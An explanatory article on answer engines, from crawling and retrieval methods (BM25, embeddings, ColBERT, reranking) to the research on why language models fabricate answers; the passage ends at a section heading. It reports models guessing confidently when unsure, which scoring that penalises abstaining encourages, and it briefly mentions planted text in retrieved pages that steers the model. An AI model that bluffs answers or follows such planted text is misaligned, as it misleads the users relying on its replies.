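# Search engines built on language models: retrieval, written answers and their reliability

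## From ranked links to written answers

An answer engine is a search product that replies to a question with written text and links, either in place of a ranked list of web pages or above one. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. Google's AI Mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT search and the search product from Perplexity, a San Francisco company founded in 2022, give most of the page to the written reply. In each of these products, a traditional search engine first fetches web pages relevant to the question, and then a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes the reply. Many of the errors in written answers begin when the search engine fetches the pages.

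### The search engine and what it leaves to the user

A classical search engine crawls, indexes, matches and ranks web pages. Crawlers are programs that download pages, follow the links on them to other pages, and return from time to time to pick up changes. They miss pages behind a login and pages whose owners have told crawlers to stay away. The search company uses the downloaded copies to build its index, a searchable record of the pages it has collected. In its simplest form, this resembles the index at the back of a book. It lists the pages that contain each word and the positions where the word occurs.

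When somebody types a query such as "library Sunday hours", the engine looks up the index's list of pages for each word and keeps the pages that appear on all three lists, usually with some allowance for misspellings and synonyms. Because it searches the index instead of the live web, it can respond in a fraction of a second, but it may show last week's version of a page that changed this morning. Millions of pages can match, so the engine ranks them by a score computed from signals such as how prominently the query words appear, how many other sites link to the page, how recent it is and where the user is. The first page of results shows the ten or so pages with the highest scores.

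A traditional search engine returns a list of links. The user still has to pick one, find the relevant sentence, judge whether its author is likely to know, and compare it with a second page if the matter is important. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) write in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google used to choose what to surface, while users chose what to read and whom to trust. A search engine that writes an answer makes those choices for the user and presents the result in a paragraph or two, with little indication of how close the choices were.

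### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its makers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions closely match how real texts continue. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training on examples of good replies turns it into a program that answers questions.

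Model memory, which researchers often call parametric knowledge, is what a language model can state from training alone, without reading any source. It forms because predicting how sentences about Paris continue requires some record of facts about Paris, and training stores that record in the model's numerical parameters. Model memory stops at the date when the model's makers collected the training text. It also doesn't reliably record where a fact came from, because the same parameters hold traces of a vast number of pages.

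The context window is the text a language model can read at once, including the question and any text that other software adds. Text in the window can change the reply without changing the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an engine finds passages from pages, usually a few sentences to a few paragraphs long, and puts them in the context window for the model to use when it writes its answer. Xu and colleagues place AI Overviews much nearer to RAG than to a chatbot that replies from memory. AI Overviews uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model together with the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google argues that this grounding makes fabrication, the presentation of false or baseless statements as fact, less of a problem than in other systems. However, the model can still draw on its memory, even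 in a sentence that also uses retrieved passages, and the wording doesn't show which source it used.

### One question through the whole chain

Suppose that someone in a town called Millbrook types "is the library open Sunday?" into an answer engine.

The first decision is whether to search at all. Chat products commonly leave this to the model, which may skip the search and answer from its training text, giving opening hours, for example, that may be out of date. Google searches either way and decides whether to show a generated summary. Google says it shows one when the summary adds something beyond ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, but Xu and colleagues point out that it does not publish the criteria or thresholds.

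If a search goes ahead, the model turns the question into queries, such as "Millbrook public library opening hours" and "Millbrook library holiday closures." The user gave neither the town nor the date, so the product has to fill them in from location data and a calendar. Many towns are called Millbrook, so the search could return the wrong library. If this Sunday falls on a holiday weekend, a query about normal hours leads to an accurate page that doesn't answer the question.

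The retriever then runs each query and picks candidate passages or pages from the index. Many retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings are close together. This finds a page headed "When we're open" even though it shares few words with the query. It may also return the hours of a library in another Millbrook, because the two pages mean almost the same thing. Retrieval at this stage has to be fast, which makes it less precise. If the retriever misses the library's holiday notice, later steps can't recover it unless the engine searches again.

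A slower, more accurate model called a reranker then reorders the candidates, and the system keeps only the top few. The reranker usually scores how well a passage fits the query, and an out-of-date timetable fits as well as a current one. A business directory whose heading repeats the question almost word for word can therefore rank above the library's own page.

The software puts the selected passages in the model's context window. Depending on where it split the page, the model may get a table of opening hours without the line "from November we close an hour earlier", because that line was in the next passage, which was not selected. The passages may also contradict each other or contain text that somebody planted to steer the model.

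The model can also introduce errors when it writes the answer. It may mistake Saturday's line for Sunday's, turn "usually open" into a plain yes, or fill a gap in the passages from memory. When the passages do not settle the question, it is better for the model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. Finally, the engine attaches citations. In some designs the model adds them as it writes, and in others a separate program matches finished sentences to passages afterwards. With either method, a citation can link to a page that does not mention Sunday.

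If each of these seven steps went right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would go right about 81 percent of the time (0.97⁷). Real steps are not independent, and a good model can recover from a poor ranking by ignoring the bad passages, so the figure only illustrates how small error rates compound. Some products use a search agent, a language model that repeatedly searches and reads until it decides to answer. The repetition gives it more chances to correct mistakes, but also to make new ones.

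### Correct, supported, faithful

An answer about the library can be good or bad in three separate respects. A statement is correct if it is true of the world, whatever the cited sources say. It is supported if the cited source states or implies it, whether or not it is true. A citation is faithful if it points to a source that the model actually relied on when it wrote the statement. Say that the Millbrook library in fact closes at four on Sundays:

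| What the engine writes, and how it came about | Correct | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closes at five," copied from an old directory page and linked to that page | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Closes at four," from model memory, linked to a library home page that gives no hours | Yes | No | No |
| "Closes at four," from model memory, linked to the library's timetable, which gives four | Yes | Yes | No |
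| "Closes at five," because the model misread the library's timetable, which it links to | No | No | Yes |

In the first case, a user who clicks the link sees that the page agrees with the answer, but still arrives to find the library closed. In the third case, the answer seems faultless, and a problem would appear only if the library changed its hours. The timetable would then give the new time, but the model might still give the old one and cite the same link.

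The three properties also need different tests. Anyone can check support by reading the cited page. Checking correctness requires independent knowledge, which here might mean phoning the library. Testing faithfulness requires evidence of how the model produced the reply. One could, for example, delete the timetable from the context window and see whether the sentence changes. AI Overviews are designed so that a specific retrieved source supports each claim, but Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims they checked.

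### How the products came about

Google put answers on its results page well before it had language models to write them. Its featured snippets, introduced in 2014, are short extracts copied from a single web page and displayed above the other results with a link. A snippet could come from a bad page or lose its meaning out of context, but its sentences always came from an existing page.

The move to written answers came from research. In 2020, groups at Google and Facebook separately trained language models together with retrievers that searched Wikipedia, and the Facebook group coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation". These systems mostly answered short factual questions using a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only browser to search the open web, open pages and collect quotations before writing an answer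 with references.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and at first answered only from what its model had learned in training. According to Contrary Research, Perplexity's founders saw an opportunity because chatbots gave inaccurate information with unclear sources. In January 2023 the company released a version of its product built around sources and follow-on questions. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, called citations "a great way to marry search and LLMs" (large language models). Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine the next month. Google began a public trial of Search Generative Experience in May 2023 and opened the feature to all users in the United States a year later, renaming it AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues report that it was available in seven countries in 2024 and 229 by 2025. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. In 2025 Google introduced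 AI Mode, a conversational form of search, which was available in 40 languages by that autumn.

Lawyers had to ask whether a product that composes answers instead of returning indexed links meets the legal definition of a search engine. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had passed that mark by 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional reading of the definition, under which such a product qualifies. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, with compliance due by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

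### Present reach

Search Engine Journal reported that AI Overviews had passed 1 billion monthly users by the time of Google's results for the third quarter of 2024. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the number at over 2.5 billion in May 2026. These figures measure exposure more than preference, because Google inserts the overviews into ordinary search, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realize that a machine wrote the text.

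AI Mode is better evidence of demand because, for most of its existence, people had to open it deliberately. It had over 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to company figures reported by Search Engine Journal, and passed 1 billion monthly users by May 2026. The distinction between AI Mode and AI Overviews is now fading. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined the two into one search experience. He also said that Google's AI features sent billions of clicks to websites every week, but gave no figure for the clicks websites would have received without them.

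People also write longer queries in AI Mode, about three times the length of traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, an account of Pichai's remarks of October 2026. Pichai credited AI with the fastest year-on-year growth in search queries in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). More queries need not mean more satisfied users, since people who have to rephrase a failed question also add to the count.

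Usage figures for ChatGPT search are unusually regular because the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish the service's average monthly users in the EU. The number rose from 11.2 million in October 2024 to 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million in October 2025 and about 159 million the following April, a figure reported by Brandstätter (2026) in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI cautions against using the number for anything except legal compliance, and it covers only one region, so it can't be compared directly with Google's worldwide totals.

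Perplexity is far smaller. Srinivas said it received about 780 million queries in May 2025, which Search Engine Land's *Perplexity grows to 780 million monthly queries* compared with roughly 98 billion Google searches a week. At that rate, Google handles 780 million searches in about 80 minutes. Sacra's *Perplexity* more recently put the company's monthly users at over 100 million, counting both its search product and its agent tools.

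## Why a language model alone is an unreliable search engine

The products described so far all keep a search index beside the language model. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four Google researchers, asked whether the index was needed. The paper observed that people with a question want an expert's answer, while a search engine gives them references to read. Language models could already write something that looked like an answer, but the paper called them "dilettantes" because they were prone to fabrication and could not point to the documents behind their statements.

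To make language models more reliable for search, "Rethinking Search" proposed training a single model on the text of a collection together with the identifiers of its documents. Training would replace indexing, and running the model would replace retrieval and ranking. Asked about the health effects of red wine, the model would set out the evidence for benefits and risks, with references. The paper also listed obstacles. The model would need an identifier for each of the web's billions of documents. New documents arrive all the time, and training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). Deletion looked even harder, because privacy law can require a search company to remove every trace of a document.

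### Models that output document identifiers

A year later, three of the four and ten colleagues built the most literal version of the idea, a model that takes a question and outputs the identifier of a document that answers it (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2022, *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*). This approach is now called generative retrieval. The model is trained on two kinds of examples. Some pair the opening words of a document with its identifier, so that the model memorizes the collection, and others pair a question with the identifier of a relevant document. When a user asks a question, the model generates an identifier piece by piece. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial identifiers at each step, which produces a ranked list.

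Much depends on the form of the identifiers. Each document can have its own new symbol in the model's vocabulary, but then the vocabulary grows with the collection. A document can instead have an arbitrary number, which the model spells out digit by digit. Tay and colleagues also tried numbers that reflect a document's subject. They sorted the documents into ten clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, then kept splitting any cluster of more than 100 documents into ten. A document's identifier is its path through the clusters, so documents on similar subjects share their first digits.

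The model ranked the right document first for 33.9 percent of questions in a collection of 10,000 documents, compared with 12.4 percent for a standard embedding-based retriever. Its lead shrank from 21.5 percentage points to nearly 7 in a collection about 30 times as large.

Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?*, then tested generative retrieval on up to 8.8 million passages. They scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each question of 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10. Among 100,000 passages, a small generative model scored 82.4 out of 100, about level with an embedding-based retriever at 83.2. Among all 8.8 million, the best generative model scored 26.7. Some of that drop would affect any retriever, since more passages compete for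 the top place. The real questions used for training also covered only 6 percent of the passages in the full set, compared with 93 percent in the small one. Machine-written questions about each passage helped more than any other technique. Making the model bigger did not solve the problem, as one with 11 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 3 billion.

Changing collections proved to be a problem, as Metzler and colleagues had expected. *DSI++* (2022) showed that a model forgets earlier documents as it learns new batches, and used machine-generated questions to reduce the forgetting. Research since then has often used small collections. The two full collections in *Computed, not Memorized* (2026), for instance, hold about 110,000 and 74,000 documents.

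The large exception is *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which reports a generative retriever for 201 million web pages, built at Octen, a company that develops a web search service. It handles navigational queries, in which the user wants one particular page, such as "nyt connections" for the New York Times puzzle. Each page's identifier is a pair of numbers between 0 and 65,535, and the software lets the model produce only pairs that belong to a real page. The model learned from 1.1 billion pairs of a query and a clicked page, recorded up to August 2026. On navigational traffic from September, it ranked the right page first 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.5 percent for an embedding-based retriever with an adjustment for popularity.

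Increasing the collection from 2 million to 201 million pages lowered this model's accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 10.0 points for the embedding-based retriever with the popularity adjustment and 22.2 without it. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) had found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In an embedding index, each added page may lie close to a query by chance, whereas a model trained on clicks has already concentrated its probability on the pages people want.

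Even so, the model learned each page only from its address and the queries that led there, not from the page's text. A table of past clicks ranks the right page first for 58.9 percent of the same traffic. Putting the generative model behind that table raises the figure to 62.5 percent, only 0.7 points more than using the embedding-based retriever instead. For new queries seeking pages that few earlier queries had reached, the generative model succeeded 14.3 percent of the time, compared with 24.3 percent for embeddings and 25.5 percent for BM25, an old formula that matches words. About 19 percent of navigational clicks went to pages with no earlier clicks, and the model can't return a page before training on it. Deleting a page is easy, though, because removing it from the table of identifiers removes it from all results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that a search engine that also answers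 questions on a topic still needs its embedding index.

They also asked six general-purpose language models to name the target page from memory. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the exact address right for 37.5 percent of the traffic and the right site for 52.4 percent. A model often names the right site but gives a wrong address within it, and that address may not exist, because nothing restricts the model to real ones.

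### Why a model states what it never learned

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

One explanation for why language models make false statements starts with the base model, a model that has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Its central idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. For example, if a model cannot tell a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates, any date it gives will usually be wrong.

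To make this exact, take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text is a sample from a probability distribution p, which Kalai and colleagues generously assume contains no errors. The base model has its own distribution, p̂. Now imagine a quiz called "Is it valid?", in which half the items are valid statements drawn from p and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The model takes the quiz by a simple rule: a statement counts as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

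err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the rule labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the total probability that p̂ and p give to the statements above the cutoff.

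The inequality follows from counting the two kinds of mistake in the quiz separately. Twice err_iiv equals the share of errors that the rule accepts plus the share of valid items that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under p̂, so the model's total probability of generating accepted errors is at least the share of errors accepted. The rule rejects statements at or below the cutoff, and p̂ and p give these statements the same total probability, to within δ. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of that total under p̂, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors that the model generates. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

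If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the cutoff of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the correct one, which makes up half the quiz. err_iiv is therefore 1/2. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is 0, and |V|/|E| is 1/364. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. This closely matches the actual error rate, since a date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365.

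A model could avoid the error by always replying "I don't know", but its δ would then be large, because it would put all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text. A model with a large δ could fit that text better by scaling some probabilities up or down, so ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero and produces fabrication as a by-product of imitating the text well.

How many facts are missing from the training text? Nobody can count them directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate the number. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, then the chance that the next observation is of something new is about a fifth. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts without a pattern, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. For such facts they prove, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

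err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the researchers expect a base model to fabricate answers to at least 20 percent of birthday questions. The correction terms lower this minimum when the sample is small. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for 100 million. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays the model never saw.

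Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and gets it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

When developers train a pretrained model to be a useful assistant, they could in principle teach it to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess never scores lower than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

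They propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. With confidence c, the expected score of a guess is c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For the model that is 30 percent sure, this gives:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
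|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Some school examinations already deduct points for wrong answers. Unlike most earlier work on fabrication, the proposal would state the threshold in the question itself and change the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing, they would easily outweigh a separate test of fabrication.

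*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that fabrication is inevitable for any computable model, whatever the incentives. The proof lists all models and all inputs, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model is wrong on the second input, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. But the proof counts an abstention as a failure, and it doesn't estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model that can abstain doesn't have to state falsehoods.

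*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account, based on the internal workings of ten fairly small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model began its reply, the researchers measured how much it favoured the likeliest opening of an answer over the likeliest opening of an abstention. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models carried some sign that a question had no answer. Even so, they favoured answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average. The researchers traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the total. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. Adding a small program that read these components made the decision to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points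 more accurate. This suggests that models sometimes fabricate answers because they fail to use information they already carry. The finding fits the incentive argument reasonably well, since training that rewards guesses would probably weaken the push towards abstaining, though the experiments did not test that.

Rewarding a model for abstaining when it is unsure can reduce its wrong answers, but it also tends to reduce its correct ones. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". On multiple-choice medical questions, an abstention reward of 0.3 cut the wrong answers of a model with 4 billion parameters from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. Its correct answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48.0 percent, so it lost almost one correct answer for every wrong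 one it avoided. Some loss is expected, because with this reward guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 65 percent confidence. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, abstained on every question when trained with the same reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, it abstained too rarely at the start for the reward to reinforce the behavior. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the trade-off appeared in most of the settings.

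### How often current models guess

Researchers measure a model's memory with closed-book tests, in which the model answers without searching. OpenAI released one of the best known, SimpleQA, in October 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single undisputed answer, and its grading separates wrong answers from questions not attempted. The question writers kept only questions that at least one of OpenAI's models had answered incorrectly, which makes the test harder than a random sample of factual questions. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got about 38 percent right.

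OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. The set also overrepresents some topics and has too many near-identical questions. In 2025 Haas and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 72 percent of them correctly that November. Both sets are public, so newer models may have been trained on the questions, which makes high scores harder to interpret. The original set has also been used to test AI Overviews, which, unlike a language model alone, use search.

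*AA-Omniscience*, a newer test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. A language model wrote its 6,000 questions, which cover six fields, from academic and industry sources. This allows a large test but makes the answer key partly a model's work. The main index runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong ones lower it and refusals carry no penalty, so 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for an error, or a confidence threshold of 50 percent.

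When the test appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. After GPT-6 Astra was released in 2026, it led with 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 67 percent, and a score of 43, Artificial Analysis reported. These two figures imply that it answered about 24 questions in 100 wrongly and left only about nine without a full answer. Models could recall many more facts than a year earlier, but even the one with the most correct answers still usually guessed when it lacked the answer.

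The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions that it could not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Such differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, as one would expect from the incentive argument.

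The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly is wrong on about 24 percent of all questions if its rate is 59 percent, and on fewer than 2 percent if its rate is 4 percent. A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know much, because it can get that rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to. The lowest rate in one set of results from Artificial Analysis, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

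### Which causes retrieval removes

Retrieval helps most when the model doesn't know a fact. Once a page that gives a person's birthday is in the context window, the model can read the date instead of recalling it, so it no longer matters how often, if at all, the date appeared in the training text. The index also solves many of the problems that defeated the plan to replace it. An engine can add or delete pages without retraining the model, and it can take its links from stored addresses.

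Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about guessing applies to any language model, including one that searches. If the search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong scoring still favors a guess. In chat products that let the model decide whether to search, an overconfident model may answer with a guess and never search. Retrieval also doesn't fix mistakes in counting or calculation, and it can introduce falsehoods from the web that the model had not learned.

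A model may not notice when the retrieved text lacks the answer. Two of Nguyen and colleagues' three test sets gave the model passages to read, and the unanswerable questions in those sets were the ones the passages couldn't answer.

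## Finding and ranking the passages

Retrieval can supply a missing fact only if the right passage reaches the model. The retriever typically picks perhaps a thousand candidates, and the reranker keeps the best few.

Before any search, software splits each page into passages. A common method is a sliding window, which takes, say, sentences 1 to 10, then 6 to 15, then 11 to 20, so that a sentence at the edge of one passage is in the middle of another, with its context around it. Short passages match narrow questions more precisely but may lose a heading or a qualification, while long passages keep the context but mix several subjects.

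Embeddings increase the computation needed to keep the index up to date, because a neural network has to process every new or changed passage. An engine that switches to a new embedding model has to process its whole index again, since embeddings from different models are not comparable.

### Matching words: BM25

BM25 is a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains. It grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s, and engines still use it because it is fast and needs no training. For a passage D and a query Q made up of the words q₁, q₂ and so on, the score is

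score(D, Q) = Σᵢ IDF(qᵢ) · f(qᵢ, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(qᵢ, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D|/avgdl)]

IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)]

- f(qᵢ, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
- IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. N is the number of passages in the index and n(q) is the number that contain the word.
- k₁, often 1.2, controls how quickly repetition stops helping. However often a word occurs, its contribution stays below k₁ + 1 times its IDF.
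- |D| is the length of the passage in words and avgdl is the average length. The constant b, usually 0.75, sets how much a long passage loses for its length.

For example, a user might search for "library Sunday hours" in an index of 1,000 passages that average 10 words. Passage A reads "The library is open on Sunday from noon to four." It has 10 words and contains "library" and "Sunday" once each, so each of those words adds exactly its IDF. Passage B reads "Sunday hours at the library vary, so check library hours online before your Sunday visit." It has 15 words and contains each query word twice, so each word adds 2 · 2.2 / (2 + 1.2 · 1.375), or about 1.21, times its IDF.

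| Query word | Passages containing it | IDF | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| library | 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Sunday | 50 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.60 |
| hours | 200 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Total | | | 5.29 | 8.31 |

Passage B wins easily, although only A answers the question. BM25 has no way to connect "open from noon to four" with "hours".

### Matching meaning: embeddings

Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, uses one encoder for queries and one for passages. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The two encoders are often copies of the same network, as in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026). The encoder in that paper produces a list of numbers for each word or word piece, then averages the lists into a single embedding for the whole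 text. A passage's score is the inner product of its embedding and the query's, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The encoder learns from pairs of a query and a relevant passage. For each pair, training also supplies irrelevant passages, called negatives, and adjusts the network to reduce a contrastive loss:

loss = −ln[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))]

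Here s⁺ is the score of the relevant passage and each s⁻ is the score of a negative. If the relevant passage scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 1, the fraction is about 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If the relevant passage scores 3 and the negatives score 5 and 1, the loss rises to 2.14. Many of the negatives are passages that belong to other queries in the same training batch. The model learns finer distinctions from "hard" negatives, which resemble the right passage but don't answer the query.

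The engine computes the passage embeddings in advance, so at search time it has to encode only the query. But comparing the query with a billion embeddings of 1,000 numbers each would still take a trillion multiplications. Approximate nearest-neighbor search avoids most of them. One popular method links each embedding to some of its neighbors. The search starts at one embedding, moves to whichever neighbor is closest to the query and repeats this until it finds nothing closer. It examines only a tiny part of the index, so it sometimes misses the best match.

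An embedding has a fixed size, however much the passage contains. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) calls this the "single-vector bottleneck". A high score may reflect the general subject of a passage rather than the one detail that matters. For example, a long page about a library can have almost the same embedding with or without its sentence on Sunday opening. When Killingback and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 28,672 numbers, larger embeddings brought steady but shrinking gains on questions like those used in training, but made the results worse on some less familiar tasks.

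### Between words and embeddings: SPLADE and ColBERT

Learned sparse retrieval keeps the word index but uses a neural network to choose which words each passage is indexed under. In SPLADE, the best-known example, the network gives each passage a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Training penalizes weights above zero, so most entries end up at zero and the rest fit in an ordinary word index. Passage A above might get a weight for "hours", a word it does not contain. Queries can get extra words in the same way. If the network misinterprets a word, it can also add misleading terms.

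Multi-vector retrieval keeps an embedding for each word or word piece instead of averaging them. ColBERT, introduced in 2020, is the standard example. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, write its score as

S(Q, D) = (1/L) · Σ_q max_p ⟨q, p⟩

where L is the number of embeddings in the query, q is one of them, p is an embedding from the passage and ⟨q, p⟩ is their inner product. Each part of the query looks for its best match anywhere in the passage, and the score is the average of those matches. The embedding for "Sunday" can therefore find the one sentence about Sunday in a long passage.

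This precision requires more computation and storage. Comparing a query of 10 word pieces with a passage of 200 takes 2,000 inner products instead of one, and the index has to store 200 embeddings for the passage. *LEMUR* (2026) attributes the limited adoption of multi-vector engines to slow response times. It proposes training a model to condense the many embeddings into one for a fast first search.

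### Fusing and reranking the lists

Keyword and embedding methods make different mistakes, so many engines run both. Their scores aren't comparable, since a BM25 score of 8.31 and an inner product of 0.7 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions in each list:

RRF(d) = Σ_r 1 / (k + rank_r(d))

The sum runs over the lists r, and k is a constant, usually 60, that keeps first place in a single list from deciding the result. Suppose that BM25 ranks three documents X, Y, Z and an embedding model ranks them Y, Z, X:

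| Document | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| X | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |

Y comes first because both lists place it high. The formula gives every list the same weight, so a poor retriever can make the combined ranking worse than a good retriever's list alone.

A reranker then processes the query together with each candidate passage, so it can check whether "noon to four" refers to Sunday or to Saturday. An encoder has to summarize the passage before the query is known. Some rerankers, called cross-encoders, score one passage at a time, while others compare two passages or sort a whole list.

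A reranker can't do any of its work in advance, because the work depends on the query. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece it reads. A reranker with 32 billion parameters that reads 1,000 passages of 300 word pieces each therefore needs about 19 quadrillion operations for one query, so engines rerank only a short list. Developers can also move part of the computation into training. For example, Killingback and colleagues trained some of their encoders to reproduce the differences between a cross-encoder's scores.

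### What each layer adds

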